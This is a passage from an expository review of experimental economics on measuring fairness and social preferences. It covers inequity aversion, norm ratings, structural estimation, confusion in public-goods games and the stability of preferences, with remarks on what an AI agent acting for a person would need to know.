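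One choice can't reveal both m and b. If the first player in the 1,000-kroner case keeps 700, she could be a strict egalitarian with b = 5, who takes 200 more than the 500 she considers fair, or a liberal egalitarian with b = 30, who takes 33 more than the 667 she considers fair. Her choice in the second player's position would distinguish the two, because a strict egalitarian would again keep 700, while a liberal egalitarian would keep about 367.

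The students offered their partners 27% on average; 31% of the offers were zero and 27% were exactly half. Because 75 of the 96 students offered less than any of the ideals required, Cappelen and colleagues estimated the proportion of students holding each ideal rather than classifying individuals. They estimated that 43.5% were strict egalitarians, 38.1% liberal egalitarians and 18.4% libertarians. The standard errors are 9, 9 and 7 percentage points, so the ranking of the two largest groups is uncertain. Leaving out any of the ideals made the model fit clearly worse.

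About 35% of the students put so little weight on fairness that their most common choice was to offer nothing. The model also assigns fairness ideals to these students, although their choices are weak evidence of what they thought was fair.

If the students picked whichever ideal suited them in each game, they could justify keeping 59% on average in the games where the ideals can disagree, compared with 50% in the games where all the ideals require an equal split. They asked for 73% and 71% respectively, a difference that was not statistically significant.

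Fehr and Charness report that a 2013 study of Norwegian and German students estimated that 22.5% were strict egalitarians, 42.5% liberal egalitarians and 35% libertarians. The strict egalitarian share was 21 points lower than in the 2007 study, a difference of more than twice the standard error of the 2007 estimate. It is unclear from these figures whether the difference came from the people or the procedure, but they give little reason to treat the 2007 proportions as constants.

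Differences between countries are larger still. Almås and colleagues asked representative samples in 60 countries to redistribute $6 between two workers, one of whom had received all of it. Nearly 75% of participants in India and China held what the researchers classed as a libertarian ideal, compared with 10–15% in Canada, Australia and Norway. Participants were dividing other people's money, so their choices show what they thought was fair but not how much they would give up for it.

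An agent can't work out what a person considers fair from an ordinary dictator game. Fehr and Charness cite a study that classed some people as inequality averse based on games without earned money. When the money was earned, 60% of these people took performance into account, for example by giving more to the better performer, while the other 40% always chose equal shares. The agent would need to see the person divide money that people had earned in different ways, and to know who contributed what and how much was due to luck.

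An agent would also need to know how the person it represents judges merit. Several experiments found that most people reward actual performance even after learning that a disadvantaged worker would have done much better with equal opportunities. An agent that corrected for unequal opportunities might be fairer than the person it represents, but it would predict that person's judgments poorly. Bargaining can also fail when two people with different ideals of fairness each think their own demand is modest.

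### Norms and wording

Krupka and Weber, in a study published in 2013, measured social norms separately from behaviour. They described a dictator's possible actions to people and asked them to rate how socially appropriate each one was. A rater earned money only by giving the same rating as most others in the session, which rewarded her for reporting the shared view instead of her own. The ratings can then go into a utility function:

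U₁ = π₁ + g × N(a)

N(a) is the rating of action a, from −1 to 1, and g is the weight the player puts on following the norm. Suppose raters give an equal split of $10 a rating of 1, keeping $10 the player already holds −0.5, and ending up with $10 by taking the other person's money −1. A dictator with g = 3 gets a utility of 8 from the equal split, 8.5 from keeping and 7 from taking. She keeps everything in the ordinary game, but splits equally if having it all would mean taking money the recipient started with.

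Krupka and Weber found more generosity when dictators had to take, and the ratings accounted for the difference. Capraro, Halpern and Perc (2022), in *From outcome-based to language-based preferences*, list four other experiments in which this difference did not appear, so this example is less reliable than the method.

Capraro and colleagues have better evidence for their wider claim that no function of payoffs alone can describe how people behave in these games. In an experiment by List, dictators had $10 and recipients had $5. When dictators could give up to $5, about 70% gave something, with a peak at $2.50. When List also allowed them to take $1, the peak at $2.50 disappeared and the most common choice was to give nothing. Only 20% took the dollar. A function of payoffs ranks giving $2.50 against giving nothing the same way whether or not taking is possible, so it can't explain a switch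 from one to the other. In another experiment, some dictators paid $1 to avoid playing at all. A selfish person would have played and kept that dollar, and a generous one would have played and given it away.

Wording can affect people's choices even when the options stay the same. Responders in one ultimatum game were more likely to turn down an offer when the instructions called this "rejecting the proposer's offer" than when they called it "reducing the proposer's payoff". In another experiment, people chose between equal payoffs for three people and unequal payoffs with a larger total. More of them chose the larger total when it was labelled "more generous", and more chose equality when it was labelled "more fair". Engelmann and Strobel had disagreed with Fehr, Naef and Schmidt over whether people prefer equality or a larger total, and the preference seems to depend partly on the labels.

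Some effects of wording may come from beliefs instead of preferences. People cooperate at different rates in the same game depending on whether it is called "the community game" or "the Wall Street game", but the name may only change what they expect the other player to do. That explanation doesn't work for the three-person choice, because only one person makes a decision.

Capraro and colleagues conclude that utility has to depend on how actions are described, especially when the words raise moral concerns. The labelling experiments support this directly, but List's experiment supports a weaker claim. He changed the available options, so a utility function that took account of those options might be enough to explain his results.

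An agent would need to know which norm the people involved apply to an action and what they would call that action. It couldn't learn this from payoffs alone, but it could collect ratings as Krupka and Weber did. An agent that negotiates in writing also chooses some of the words, so it would have to predict the effect of its phrasing.

A moral rule can also enter the utility function without any ratings. Kant's test of an action is whether one could want everyone to act on the same principle. Alger and Weibull turned a version of this into a utility function in 2013:

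U₁ = (1 − κ) × π₁(a₁, a₂) + κ × π₁(a₁, a₁)

The first term contains the player's actual payoff, given what the other player does. The second contains the payoff she would get if the other player acted as she does, and κ, between 0 and 1, is the weight on this hypothetical payoff. In the four-player public-goods game with a return of 40 cents, contributing a dollar costs her 60 cents, but if all four contributed a dollar, each would gain 60 cents. The same formula, extended to four players, implies that she contributes when κ is above 0.5.

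Someone who contributes because she would want everyone to do so will contribute whatever she expects the others to do, whereas one free rider can be enough to stop people with Fehr-Schmidt preferences, who dislike unequal payoffs, from contributing. To predict her choices, an agent would need to know the whole game, including what would happen if everyone acted as she did, and which people she includes in "everyone".

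### Where payoffs are enough

Payoff-based functions remain useful in the settings for which economists designed them. Players in a standard dictator game meet as equals, so an equal split is a natural standard of fairness, as Fehr and Charness point out. That split also satisfies all the fairness ideals from the production game. Capraro and colleagues themselves accept that these functions explain giving, rejecting and cooperating well in the standard games. An agent also needs much less information to use them, because it has to observe only who gets what.

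People who hire, trade or work together seldom meet on those terms. For such cases, Fehr and Charness suggest a modified function that keeps the envy and guilt terms but measures them from what a person thinks she is due instead of from the other person's payoff. The liberal egalitarian who was due 667 kroner would feel short-changed if she got 550 and her partner 450. There is no inequality in that division under the original function, because both players end up with the same amount after subtracting what they invested. The modified function still doesn't account for intentions. The responder's fair share of 10 units is the same whether or not the proposer could have offered 5, so the function can't explain the rise in rejections from 18% to 44%.

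## Estimating the parameters

Structural estimation fits the parameters of a stated utility function to people's choices, using a model of the errors they make. The error model is needed because people are rarely perfectly consistent. Without it, one careless choice could rule out every possible α and β.

### From choices to numbers

The usual model adds a random amount to the utility of each option and assumes that the person picks the option with the higher total. Under a standard assumption about how the random amounts vary, she picks option X over option Y with probability

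P(X) = exp(μU(X)) / [exp(μU(X)) + exp(μU(Y))]

This is the logit choice rule, and μ is her choice sensitivity. At μ = 0, she chooses either option with equal probability. When μ is large, she picks the option with the higher utility almost every time.

The likelihood of a set of parameter values is the probability, under those values, of all the choices a person made. If the person's errors are independent, the likelihood is the product of the probabilities of the separate choices. A computer then searches for the values that maximize the likelihood.

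Suppose a woman has $10 and a stranger has $2, and she can pay to raise the stranger's payoff to $6. She pays when the price is $1 or $2 but refuses when it is $3. She stays ahead whether or not she pays, so only β matters. Paying c dollars shrinks her lead by c + 4 and changes her utility by β(c + 4) − c. Paying $1 is worthwhile if β is above 0.2, $2 if β is above 0.33, and $3 if β is above 0.43. If she made no errors, her β is between 0.33 and 0.43. The table shows the probability of each of her choices under the logit rule when μ = 1.

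| β | Pays $1 | Pays $2 | Refuses to pay $3 | Likelihood (product) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.83 | 0.13 |
| 0.4 | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.24 |
| 0.6 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.23 | 0.17 |

Of these three values, 0.4 fits best, but her choices can't determine μ. Raising μ to 5 lifts the likelihood at β = 0.4 to 0.64, and because one β fits all three choices, an even higher μ always fits better. Inconsistent choices would make it possible to estimate μ. If she had paid $1 and $3 but refused to pay $2, no β would fit all three choices, so at least one would have to count as an error. Offering her prices between $2 and $3 would narrow the range for β.

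Her choices also can't be used to estimate α, because she never has less than the stranger. A suitable test would let her choose between getting $4 while the stranger gets $10 and getting $3 while the stranger gets $6. She should prefer the second option only if her α is above one third.

Most of the classic games provide limited information about players' social preferences. A responder who rejects a low ultimatum offer reveals something about her aversion to being behind (α) but nothing about her aversion to being ahead (β), since accepting would have left her behind. Offers above half would put her ahead, but she would accept them at any β below 1. A dictator's gift depends on β, but in the Fehr-Schmidt function it shows only whether β is above or below 0.5. A proposer's offer depends on both his β and his beliefs about what responders will reject.

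### The 1999 calibration

When Fehr and Schmidt proposed their function in 1999, they chose a distribution of α and β to match published results from the ultimatum game. They restated the distribution in *On Inequity Aversion* (2009), a reply to critics. The last two columns of the table show what the distribution implies for the ultimatum game if proposers know how common each type is.

| Share of people | α | β | Smallest share accepted | Share offered |
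|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0 | 0 | 0% | 33% |
| 30% | 0.5 | 0.25 | 25% | 44% |
| 30% | 1 | 0.6 | 33% | 50% |
| 10% | 4 | 0.6 | 44% | 50% |

A selfish proposer who offers 25% keeps 75%, but only 60% of responders accept, so he expects 45% of the money. Offering a third leaves him 67% with a 90% chance of acceptance, or 60% on average. Offering 44% leaves him 56% for certain. He therefore offers a third. By the same calculation, a proposer who feels some guilt offers 44% if his β is between about 0.24 and 0.5, and half if it is higher.

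This distribution fits the offers Fehr and Schmidt had in mind, in which about 40% of proposers offered half, 30% between 40% and half, and 30% less. But it would fit equally well if its value of 0.25 were 0.45, or if its value of 0.6 were 0.9. Fehr and Schmidt then used the distribution to predict behaviour in four other games, two with competition among proposers or responders and two with contributions to a common fund.

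Shaked's pamphlet *The Rhetoric of Inequity Aversion* (2005) attacked this step. He pointed out that ultimatum data can't show which α goes with which β unless the same people play both roles. The pairing matters in the public-goods game with punishment, where one player with α of at least 1.5 and β of at least 0.6 can be enough to sustain cooperation. In the table, the 10% with α = 4 meet this condition. If they swapped β values with people whose β is zero, the overall proportions of each α and β would stay the same, but nobody would meet the condition.

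Shaked also showed how much could depend on choosing 0.6 as the highest β. In the game with five competing responders, the Fehr-Schmidt function predicts that the proposer gets almost everything if at least one responder is selfish. The chance of that is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%, close to the 80% of responders who, by Fehr and Schmidt's account, accepted less than 2% of the money. The prediction also requires the proposer's β to be below 5/6, because a proposer with more guilt would rather share. Every proposer meets this condition when the highest β is 0.6, but if it were 0.84, 40% of proposers would not, and the predicted frequency of this outcome would drop from 83% to 50%.

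A person with β = 0.84 would give up more than $5 to raise a poorer person's payoff by $1, so 0.6 is the more believable guess. Shaked correctly argued that the ultimatum data couldn't be used to distinguish between the two values. He also objected that Fehr and Schmidt had called their test "rather crude" in 1999 but claimed "quantitatively accurate predictions" for it in a later survey.

Binmore and Shaked (2010), in *Experimental economics*, used this work as a case study in how the field could tighten its standards. They accused Fehr and Schmidt of changing the parameters to suit new data. In three later papers on contracts, Fehr and Schmidt and their co-authors had replaced the four types with a two-type model in which 60% of people were selfish and 40% had α = 2 and β = 0.6.

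Fehr and Schmidt circulated a reply before the article appeared, saying they had never claimed that the ultimatum data identified a single distribution. They had switched to two types because the contract games were tedious to solve with four, and they had used the same two types in all three papers. They added that those papers used the theory to interpret results, not to test it. One of their main results was that a voluntary bonus after the work is done works better than a generous wage paid in advance, and the theory predicts this whatever the mix of selfish and fair-minded people.

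The numerical predictions for that experiment were less consistently accurate. The two-type model predicted an average wage of 15.0 and average effort of 5.4, and Fehr and Schmidt observed 15.0 and 5.2. It predicted an average bonus of 6.2, but employers paid an average of 10.4.

Eckel and Gintis (2009), in *Blaming the Messenger*, sided with Fehr and Schmidt and called Binmore and Shaked's critique deeply flawed. In a rejoinder with the same title as their original article, Binmore and Shaked answered that neither reply had disputed any of their facts.

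The two sides agree that many distributions fit the ultimatum results. Some of the theory's predictions hold whichever distribution is right, including that competing proposers will offer the responder almost everything. The shares of 30, 30, 30 and 10%, however, are a reasonable illustration that nobody estimated. Nunnari and Pozzi note that later theorists have nonetheless used them as a benchmark for policy recommendations. A designer who programmed an agent to expect 10% of its counterparts to have an α of 4 would be relying on a guess.

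### One average person, three types or 160 individuals

In *The Many Faces of Human Sociality*, Bruhin, Fehr and Schunk (2018) designed a set of choices that let them estimate α and β together. Students in Zurich played 39 dictator games, each a choice between two allocations on a budget line. The slope of the line determined how much of her own payoff a student had to give up to change the other person's. In 13 of the games the student was always behind, in 13 she was always ahead, and in 13 her choice determined whether she was ahead or behind. The slopes varied widely, and many were chosen to distinguish slight concern for others from pure selfishness.

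Bruhin and colleagues' utility function is a weighted average of the two payoffs, like Charness and Rabin's. The weight on the other player's payoff, w, is −α when the student is behind and β when she is ahead. These are the Fehr-Schmidt signs, which the values below also use; Bruhin and colleagues define α with the opposite sign, like Charness and Rabin's σ. A kind act by the other player adds γ to w, which is positive if the student rewards kindness, and an unkind act adds δ, which is negative if she punishes unkindness. She pays up to w/(1 − w) dollars to raise the other player's payoff by $1, so if she pays a dollar, her w is at least 0.5.

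To estimate γ and δ, Bruhin and colleagues repeated all 39 choices after a kind move and again after an unkind one. In one kind move, the other player could have settled for 550 points for the student and 530 for himself, but instead let her choose between 1,050 for her with 270 for him, and 690 for her with 390 for him. Both options were better for her and worse for him. If she is more willing to pick the second option here than when the same choice comes with no history, the difference is positive reciprocity. The students also rated the kindness of such moves on a scale from 1 to 5, and the averages ranged from 2.1 to 2.8 for the unkind moves and from 3.8 to 4.8 for the kind ones.

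The 174 students who came to both sessions made all 117 choices twice, three months apart. Bruhin and colleagues dropped 14 whose choices were too erratic to fit, then estimated the parameters in three ways.

The first treats everybody as one representative agent and fits a single set of parameters to all the choices. The second is a finite mixture model, which assumes that there are a few types of people and estimates each type's parameters and its share of the population. Nobody has to say in advance what the types are like. With three types, the likelihood of one student's choices is

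L = p₁L₁ + p₂L₂ + p₃L₃

where p₁ is the first type's share of the population and L₁ is the likelihood of her choices if she belongs to that type. The third way fits separate parameters to every student.

Once the types are known, Bayes' rule gives the probability that a particular person belongs to each. Suppose half of all people had β = 0.2 and half had β = 0.6. The woman who paid $1 and $2 but not $3 would make those choices with probability 0.13 if her β were 0.2 and 0.17 if it were 0.6. The probability that she has the higher β is therefore 0.17/(0.13 + 0.17), or about 57%. If she made the same three choices ten times, that probability would rise to about 94%. With 117 choices from each student, Bruhin and colleagues could assign almost every student to one type with near certainty.

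These are their estimates from the first session.

| | Share | α | β | γ (kindness) | δ (unkindness) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Representative agent | 100% | −0.083 | 0.261 | 0.072 | −0.042 |
| Strongly altruistic | 40.5% | −0.159 | 0.463 | 0.151 | −0.053 |
| Moderately altruistic | 47.4% | −0.065 | 0.130 | −0.001 | −0.027 |
| Behindness averse | 12.1% | 0.437 | −0.147 | 0.170 | −0.077 |

For the behindness-averse type, only α is clearly different from zero. Strongly altruistic students would pay 86 cents to raise the other player's payoff by $1 when ahead and 19 cents when behind. After a kind act, these amounts rise to $1.59 and 45 cents. Moderately altruistic students would pay 15 cents when ahead and 7 cents when behind.

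Bruhin and colleagues say that the behindness-averse students would pay 78 cents to lower the other player's payoff by $1 when behind. Their utility function implies about 30 cents, because w/(1 − w) is −0.437/1.437 at α = 0.437. The 78 cents seems to come from dropping the minus sign from w's value in the denominator, which gives 0.437/0.563 in magnitude.

The representative agent's estimated preferences never favour lowering anyone's payoff, so the model treats every such choice as an error. Yet at some prices up to 20% of students chose to lower someone's payoff. Allowing three types raised the average probability that the model gave to the students' actual choices from about 75% to about 80%, but it required 17 parameters instead of five. Separate estimates for 160 students require 800 parameters, and many of these are noisy, with individual values of β ranging from −1.98 to 1.00. In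 later trust games, the three types predicted what each student did about as well as the individual estimates.

The types also differ in how consistently they choose. When one option is better by 100 points of utility, equivalent to one Swiss franc, the estimated μ implies that moderately altruistic students pick it 96% of the time and behindness-averse students only 69%. An agent could predict the first group's choices fairly confidently, but it would be much less sure about the second group, which is the most likely to turn down an unequal deal.

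No statistical test determines how many types there are. Bruhin and colleagues chose three because that number gave the cleanest assignment of students to types, and because the estimates changed significantly between sessions with two or four types.

The types found also depend on the choices offered. Bruhin and colleagues found no purely selfish type, whereas Iriberri and Rey-Biel, who defined their types in advance, classed 44% and 54% of people as selfish in earlier experiments. Bruhin and colleagues suspect that many of those people were moderate altruists who would have helped if helping had been cheap enough.

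No type disliked both being ahead and being behind. This may be because the participants were students, but also because none of the 39 games allowed equal payoffs. In an experiment by Güth, Huck and Müller, 71% of proposers chose a split of 10 each over keeping 17 and offering 3, but only 33% did so when the equal split was replaced with 9 for the proposer and 11 for the responder. Someone who would give up a lot for exact equality may therefore look selfish in an experiment where equal payoffs aren't possible.

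### Estimates from 40 articles

The meta-analysis by Nunnari and Pozzi shows how much published estimates vary. Its December 2022 version covers 289 estimates from 40 articles, about half of them of α and half of β. They weighted precise estimates more heavily and allowed for correlation between estimates from the same study. They had to approximate the precision of 78 estimates because no measure of it was available.

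The weighted mean is 0.467 for α (95% interval 0.302 to 0.642) and 0.331 for β (95% interval 0.266 to 0.396). A version from earlier that year, *Meta-Analysis of Inequality Aversion Estimates* (Nunnari and Pozzi, 2022), had only 85 estimates and a mean α of 0.426, so more than tripling the number of estimates changed the mean α little.

Before weighting, though, the median α is only 0.12, and 57 of the 145 estimates (about 40%) are zero or negative. So are 21 of the 144 estimates of β. In the 140 cases with both parameters, β is at least as large as α in 83, contrary to Fehr and Schmidt's assumption. The correlation between the two is 0.04, indistinguishable from zero, whereas in the 1999 calibration people with more envy generally also have more guilt.

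Nunnari and Pozzi also checked whether researchers had published only favourable results. The number of estimates jumps just past the threshold for statistical significance, which suggests selective publication, but other tests suggest otherwise. Correcting for possible bias changes the means to 0.340 for α and 0.400 for β, so both remain positive.

A mean can still describe the people behind it poorly. Nunnari and Pozzi included the three types of Zurich students as a single average α of −0.042. This makes the students look almost indifferent to the payoff of someone ahead of them, although most would pay a little to raise it and about one in eight would pay to lower it. The overall mean β of 0.331 has a similar problem, because a person with that β would give nothing in a dictator game, while many real participants give something.

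The largest differences come from the type of task. Nunnari and Pozzi compared strategic games, in which a player's earnings also depend on what others do, with tasks in which one person chooses an allocation.

| | Strategic games | Individual choices |
|---|---|---|
| Mean α | 0.63 | 0.12 |
| Median α | 0.30 | −0.07 |
| Mean β | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| Median β | 0.12 | 0.31 |

They think α is higher in strategic games because the estimate also captures reciprocity, as it would in the experiment with the two 8/2 offers. Their explanation for β, which is more speculative, is that people may feel worse about being ahead when the outcome is entirely their own doing.

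The choice of task affects which offers an agent expects people to accept. A responder with an α of 0.63 rejects anything below 28% of the money, while one with an α of 0.12 accepts anything above 10%. An agent that took its α from allocation tasks would therefore expect responders to accept an offer of 20%, but 44% of them rejected that offer when the proposer could have offered half.

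## Whether choices in games reveal preferences that last

Estimates of α and β depend on an error model that treats mistakes as random. But in a public-goods game, a selfish player's mistakes all make her look generous, because she should contribute nothing and can't contribute less. In the four-player game where each dollar contributed returned 40 cents to the contributor, the Fehr-Schmidt function implies that anyone who contributes has a β of at least 0.6. A player who contributed because she misunderstood the rules could have a β of zero.

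### Kindness or confusion

Andreoni (1995), in *Cooperation in Public-Goods Experiments*, tried to measure how much cooperation comes from misunderstanding. Some participants played the ordinary game. Others played by the same rules, but he paid them according to their earnings rank within the group. With a fixed prize for each rank, a group can't gain by cooperating, and a player who contributes only lowers her rank. He therefore attributed contributions in this version to confusion. He concluded that about 75% of participants cooperated on average. About half were confused about the incentives, and the other half understood that free riding paid better but cooperated out of some form of kindness.

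Houser and Kurzban (2002), in *Revisiting kindness and confusion in public goods experiments*, grouped participants with computers instead of people. Contributing to a group of computers benefits no other participant, though it may save the experimenter money. They too attributed about half of all cooperation to confusion. Confusion mattered more in the early rounds, and its decline could explain the whole fall in contributions over the game. The Fehr-Schmidt function does not explain that fall.

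Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West (2016) applied the same idea to conditional cooperators, people who contribute more when others contribute more. Economists usually take this matching as a sign of fair-mindedness. But participants grouped with computers fell into the same types as participants grouped with people, and differences in how well they understood the game could explain their behaviour. In a later experiment of this kind, 83% of participants contributed when grouped with computers, and their average contribution was 89% as large as with humans. Only 7% matched the contributions of humans and gave nothing to computers.

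If contributions made when playing with computers measure confusion, the extra that people contribute when playing with humans measures concern for others. That extra is about half of all contributions in Houser and Kurzban's experiment and 11% in the later one. This estimate is rough because some people may follow a norm of cooperating even when nobody benefits.

People also seem to learn from experience to contribute less. In *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation in public-goods games*, contributions fell most when participants could see their own payoffs, whether or not they could also see what their groupmates had contributed. More than half of the participants said they were trying to make as much money as possible. Burton-Chellew and West, in *Payoff-based learning best explains the rate of decline in cooperation*, drew the same conclusion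 from 237 published games. *Confusion and Learning in the Voluntary Contributions Game* (2012) reports conflicting evidence from an experiment in which players had limited information about the game. Simple learning didn't reproduce the usual pattern of contributions, and confusion didn't necessarily increase them.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior in public goods games*, tried to remove confusion with better training, in which participants had to answer ten control questions correctly, with feedback, before continuing. Afterwards, only 2.5% in one experiment and 4% in the other gave a wrong answer about the most profitable contribution. Participants still contributed significantly more when playing with humans than with computers, and the mix of behavioural types also differed. Wang and colleagues concluded that choices do reveal motives,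 and suggested that social norms might explain why participants contributed when playing with computers.

Two letters to the journal disputed this. Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments*, pointed out that 74% of participants in the second experiment had given the wrong answer when asked a different question, used by Burton-Chellew and colleagues, about whether the most profitable contribution depends on what the others contribute. It doesn't, because contributing nothing always earns the most. The question that nearly everyone got right was only about how much to contribute when the others had put in 30 units. A player could answer that correctly and still believe that her contribution would lead others to contribute more in the same round, perhaps because she thought they would move after her.

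In *Insufficient evidence to conclude that confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior*, Fosgaard and Wengström (2024) objected that Wang and colleagues had no comparison group with less training, so nobody could tell whether the training had worked. In an earlier study by Fosgaard, Hansen and Wengström with 2,042 participants, about 40% failed a comprehension question after passing a quiz, and confusion substantially affected the distribution of behavioural types. The amount of confusion also depended on whether the instructions described the choice as giving or taking. Some wording effects that look like changes in preference may therefore be changes in understanding. In *Reply to Strømland et al*, Wang, Li and colleagues answered that experimenters should minimise confusion rather than use it to explain cooperation.

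The comparison by Wang and colleagues is good evidence that some people care about the humans they play with, but it doesn't show that the amount a person contributes is a good measure of how much she cares. Asking people whether they understood the game won't fix this. In *Increasing benefits in one-time public goods does not promote cooperation*, only 2.8% of participants reported that they had not fully understood the task, but someone who misunderstands a game may not know it.

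A designer who wants to estimate β would do better to use simple choices between stated allocations, which are harder to misunderstand. Andreoni and Miller had 176 students each play 8 to 11 dictator games in which the cost of giving varied. Fewer than 2% of the students chose inconsistently, according to *Supplemental Appendix for Social Preferences* (Fehr and Charness, 2025).

### What choices alone cannot show

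Even perfectly consistent choices don't prove that a person wants what she chooses. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents*, proved a general version of this for anyone who tries to infer a reward function, a numerical description of what someone wants, from behaviour. They write behaviour as

π = p(R)

where R is the reward function, p is the planner, meaning the procedure (flaws included) that turns what a person wants into what she does, and π is the resulting behaviour. An observer sees only π. For any R, some p would produce the same π, so behaviour alone can't rule out any reward function.

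A responder who rejects $2 out of $10 may do so because she dislikes having less than the proposer. She may want only money but be following a habit from everyday life, where refusing bad offers leads to better ones later. She may even enjoy having less and reliably do the opposite of what she wants. The last explanation is absurd only because of what we already assume about people.

Choosing the simplest explanation of a person's behaviour doesn't solve the problem. Armstrong and Mindermann show that some of the simplest explanations are useless, such as that she wants nothing and just happens to act as she does. A realistic account of human wants and biases is more complicated.

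Structural estimation avoids the problem by assuming a planner (a rule for how players turn preferences into choices), usually the logit rule. This assumption is reasonable when a player chooses between two sums of money, but not when the player has misunderstood the game.

A woman who contributes a dollar in the four-player game may care about the others, or she may mistakenly think that the dollar returns $1.20 to her instead of 40 cents. She may also expect her contribution to prompt each of the other three to put in an extra 50 cents. Their $1.50 would return 60 cents to her, and with the 40 cents from her own dollar she would break even. If she expects a larger response, she expects to profit from contributing.

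Extra data can separate these explanations. A comprehension question would reveal the mistake about the return. Asking what she expects the others to contribute, and whether that depends on her own contribution, would reveal whether she believes she can influence them. Fosgaard and colleagues paid participants for correct answers on a six-item test that asked about both the most profitable choice and the best choice for the group. The theorem still holds, because a researcher must still assume that people answer honestly and act on what they know, but these assumptions are much weaker than assuming that every contribution is deliberate.

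An agent acting for the woman could also explain that each dollar she contributes costs her 60 cents, then let her choose again. If she stops contributing, her earlier choice was probably a mistake, and the agent shouldn't treat it as evidence of her values. An agent that only needs to predict her next contribution can use the earlier choice whatever caused it, though it should expect her to contribute less as she learns.

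### The same people in four games

In *A within-subject analysis of other-regarding preferences*, Blanco, Engelmann and Normann (2011) tested whether a person's α and β in some games predict what she does in others. Each of 72 participants played four two-player games once, with £20 at stake at the start of each, and learned nothing about other people's choices until the end. Blanco and colleagues dropped 11 people whose answers didn't give one value for α and one for β.

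They calculated α from the lowest ultimatum offer each person would accept. For someone who rejects £5 and accepts £6, they took £5.50 as the point of indifference, which gives an α of 0.61. They calculated β from 21 choices in which a dictator could either keep £20 and leave the other player nothing, or give both players £x. A dictator who is indifferent between the two options has β = 1 − x/20. One who chooses the £20 over £7 each, but £8 each over the £20, has a β of about 0.63.

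Shaked had complained that ultimatum data couldn't show which α goes with which β in the same person. In this sample, the correlation between the two was −0.03, and 23 of the 61 people had a β larger than their α, contrary to Fehr and Schmidt's assumption.

The remaining decisions tested the function. Two came from a prisoner's dilemma in which one player moves first. If both players cooperate, they get £14 each. If both defect, they get £10 each. If only one defects, the defector gets £17 and the cooperator gets £7.

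| Decision | People the function picks out | People who did it | Among those picked out | Among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offer half in the ultimatum game | 33 (β above 0.5) | 29 | 18 of 33 | 11 of 26 |
| Contribute nothing to a common fund | 20 (β below 0.3) | 17 | 7 of 20 | 10 of 41 |
| Cooperate when moving first | 30 (α below 0.52) | 21 | 10 of 30 | 11 of 31 |
| Defect after the other player cooperates | 20 (β below 0.3) | 38 | 16 of 20 | 22 of 41 |

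For the first three decisions, the number of people the function picks out is not significantly different from the number who did it. But they were often different people. Someone with a β above 0.5 was not significantly more likely to offer half than anyone else, and α made no difference to whether people cooperated when moving first. (The first-mover prediction assumes that players know how common each β is. The function also allows people outside the picked-out groups to offer half or contribute nothing, depending on what they expect of others.)

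In the last decision, by contrast, far more people defected than the function predicts. But β did help to identify who defected, although the difference was just short of statistical significance.

Blanco and colleagues think that the function captures different motives in different games, and that a person with one of these motives often lacks the others. Beliefs may also be part of the explanation, since every decision in the table except defecting after the other player has cooperated requires a guess about what someone else will do.

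In *Moral Rules and Social Preferences in Co-operation Problems*, Gavassa Pérez (2022) asked people in a public-goods game what they would contribute for each amount the other player might contribute, so they didn't have to guess that amount. This preliminary work also tested the theories on individuals. Inequality aversion, concern for the worse-off player and a wish to avoid doing what one considers blameworthy were among the best explanations.

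People in the experiment by Blanco and colleagues showed some consistency across games. Those who cooperated after the other player did also tended to offer more in the ultimatum game (a correlation of 0.49) and to contribute more to the common fund (0.41). Twenty of the 61 were either cooperative in all four roles or uncooperative in all four. These people may have lasting dispositions that α and β don't describe. Most roles involved only one choice, so noise could also explain some of the weak correlations.

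When Blanco and colleagues fitted one α and one β to everybody's choices together, they got 0.91 and 0.38, close to the averages of 0.85 and 0.315 in the 1999 calibration. These averages could help an agent estimate how many people in a crowd will make equal offers, but they don't show that the theory holds for individuals. The agent shouldn't use one person's reply to an ultimatum to predict what she will contribute to a joint project.

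### The same people years later

Results are more encouraging when people face the same kind of choice again. Fehr, Epper and Senn (2023), in *The Fundamental Properties, Stability and Predictive Power of Distributional Preferences*, grouped similar people using a statistical method that weighs accuracy against simplicity. In each of four data sets, they found an inequality-averse type, an altruistic type and a mostly selfish type. These three types predicted choices left out of the fitting as well as a model with separate parameters for every person did, and substantially better than a representative agent or a machine-learning algorithm.

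Fehr and Charness report how stable the types were among 415 people in Switzerland who faced the same choices in 2017 and 2020. About 55% of the choices were identical, and 68% of the people stayed in the same type. Of those first classed as altruistic or inequality averse, 89% were in one of these two types again, but only 60% of those first classed as selfish were selfish again. The rank correlations between the two years were 0.46 and 0.43 for the two inequality parameters, so a person's rank in 2017 accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in ranks in 2020. Some of the rest is measurement error, which makes the underlying preferences look less stable than they are.

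A high percentage of people staying in the same category can also be weak evidence that preferences last. In a German panel of 2,583 people, 76% were altruistic or inequality averse in 2016, and 84.5% of that group were altruistic or inequality averse again in 2018. If people's types in 2018 had been unrelated to their types in 2016, and the overall share had stayed at 76%, then 76% of the group would still have been altruistic or inequality averse in 2018.

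These retests used the same tasks, whereas Blanco and colleagues compared different games, so the results don't conflict. Fehr and Charness add that whether a preference looks stable across situations depends on the theory used to describe it. A responder who rejects low offers only when a person chose them seems to have an unstable α, but her concern for intentions may be stable. Low correlations between games may therefore mean that the researcher is using the wrong utility function, rather than that people lack lasting preferences.

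An agent can use a person's type to predict similar choices between allocations, with periodic checks, especially on people it has classed as selfish. It has less reason to rely on the type in a new kind of deal. Some evidence suggests that economic models predict choices in new situations better than machine learning does, but it comes from choices about risk. In *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models*, Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues (2023) fitted both kinds of model to people's valuations of lotteries. Machine learning was usually slightly better within one group of participants, but its worst errors were much larger when they applied the models to other groups. At the 95th percentile, its error was 6.4 times the best achievable, compared with 2.6 times for a standard economic model. The gap almost disappeared when the groups valued the same lotteries, so unfamiliar choices seem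 to have caused the difficulty, rather than unfamiliar people.

### Stakes and life outside the laboratory

Levitt and List (2007), in *What Do Laboratory Experiments Measuring Social Preferences Reveal About the Real World?*, argued that experiments can make people look kinder than they usually are. They write the utility of an action a as

U = M(a, v, n, s) + W(a, v)

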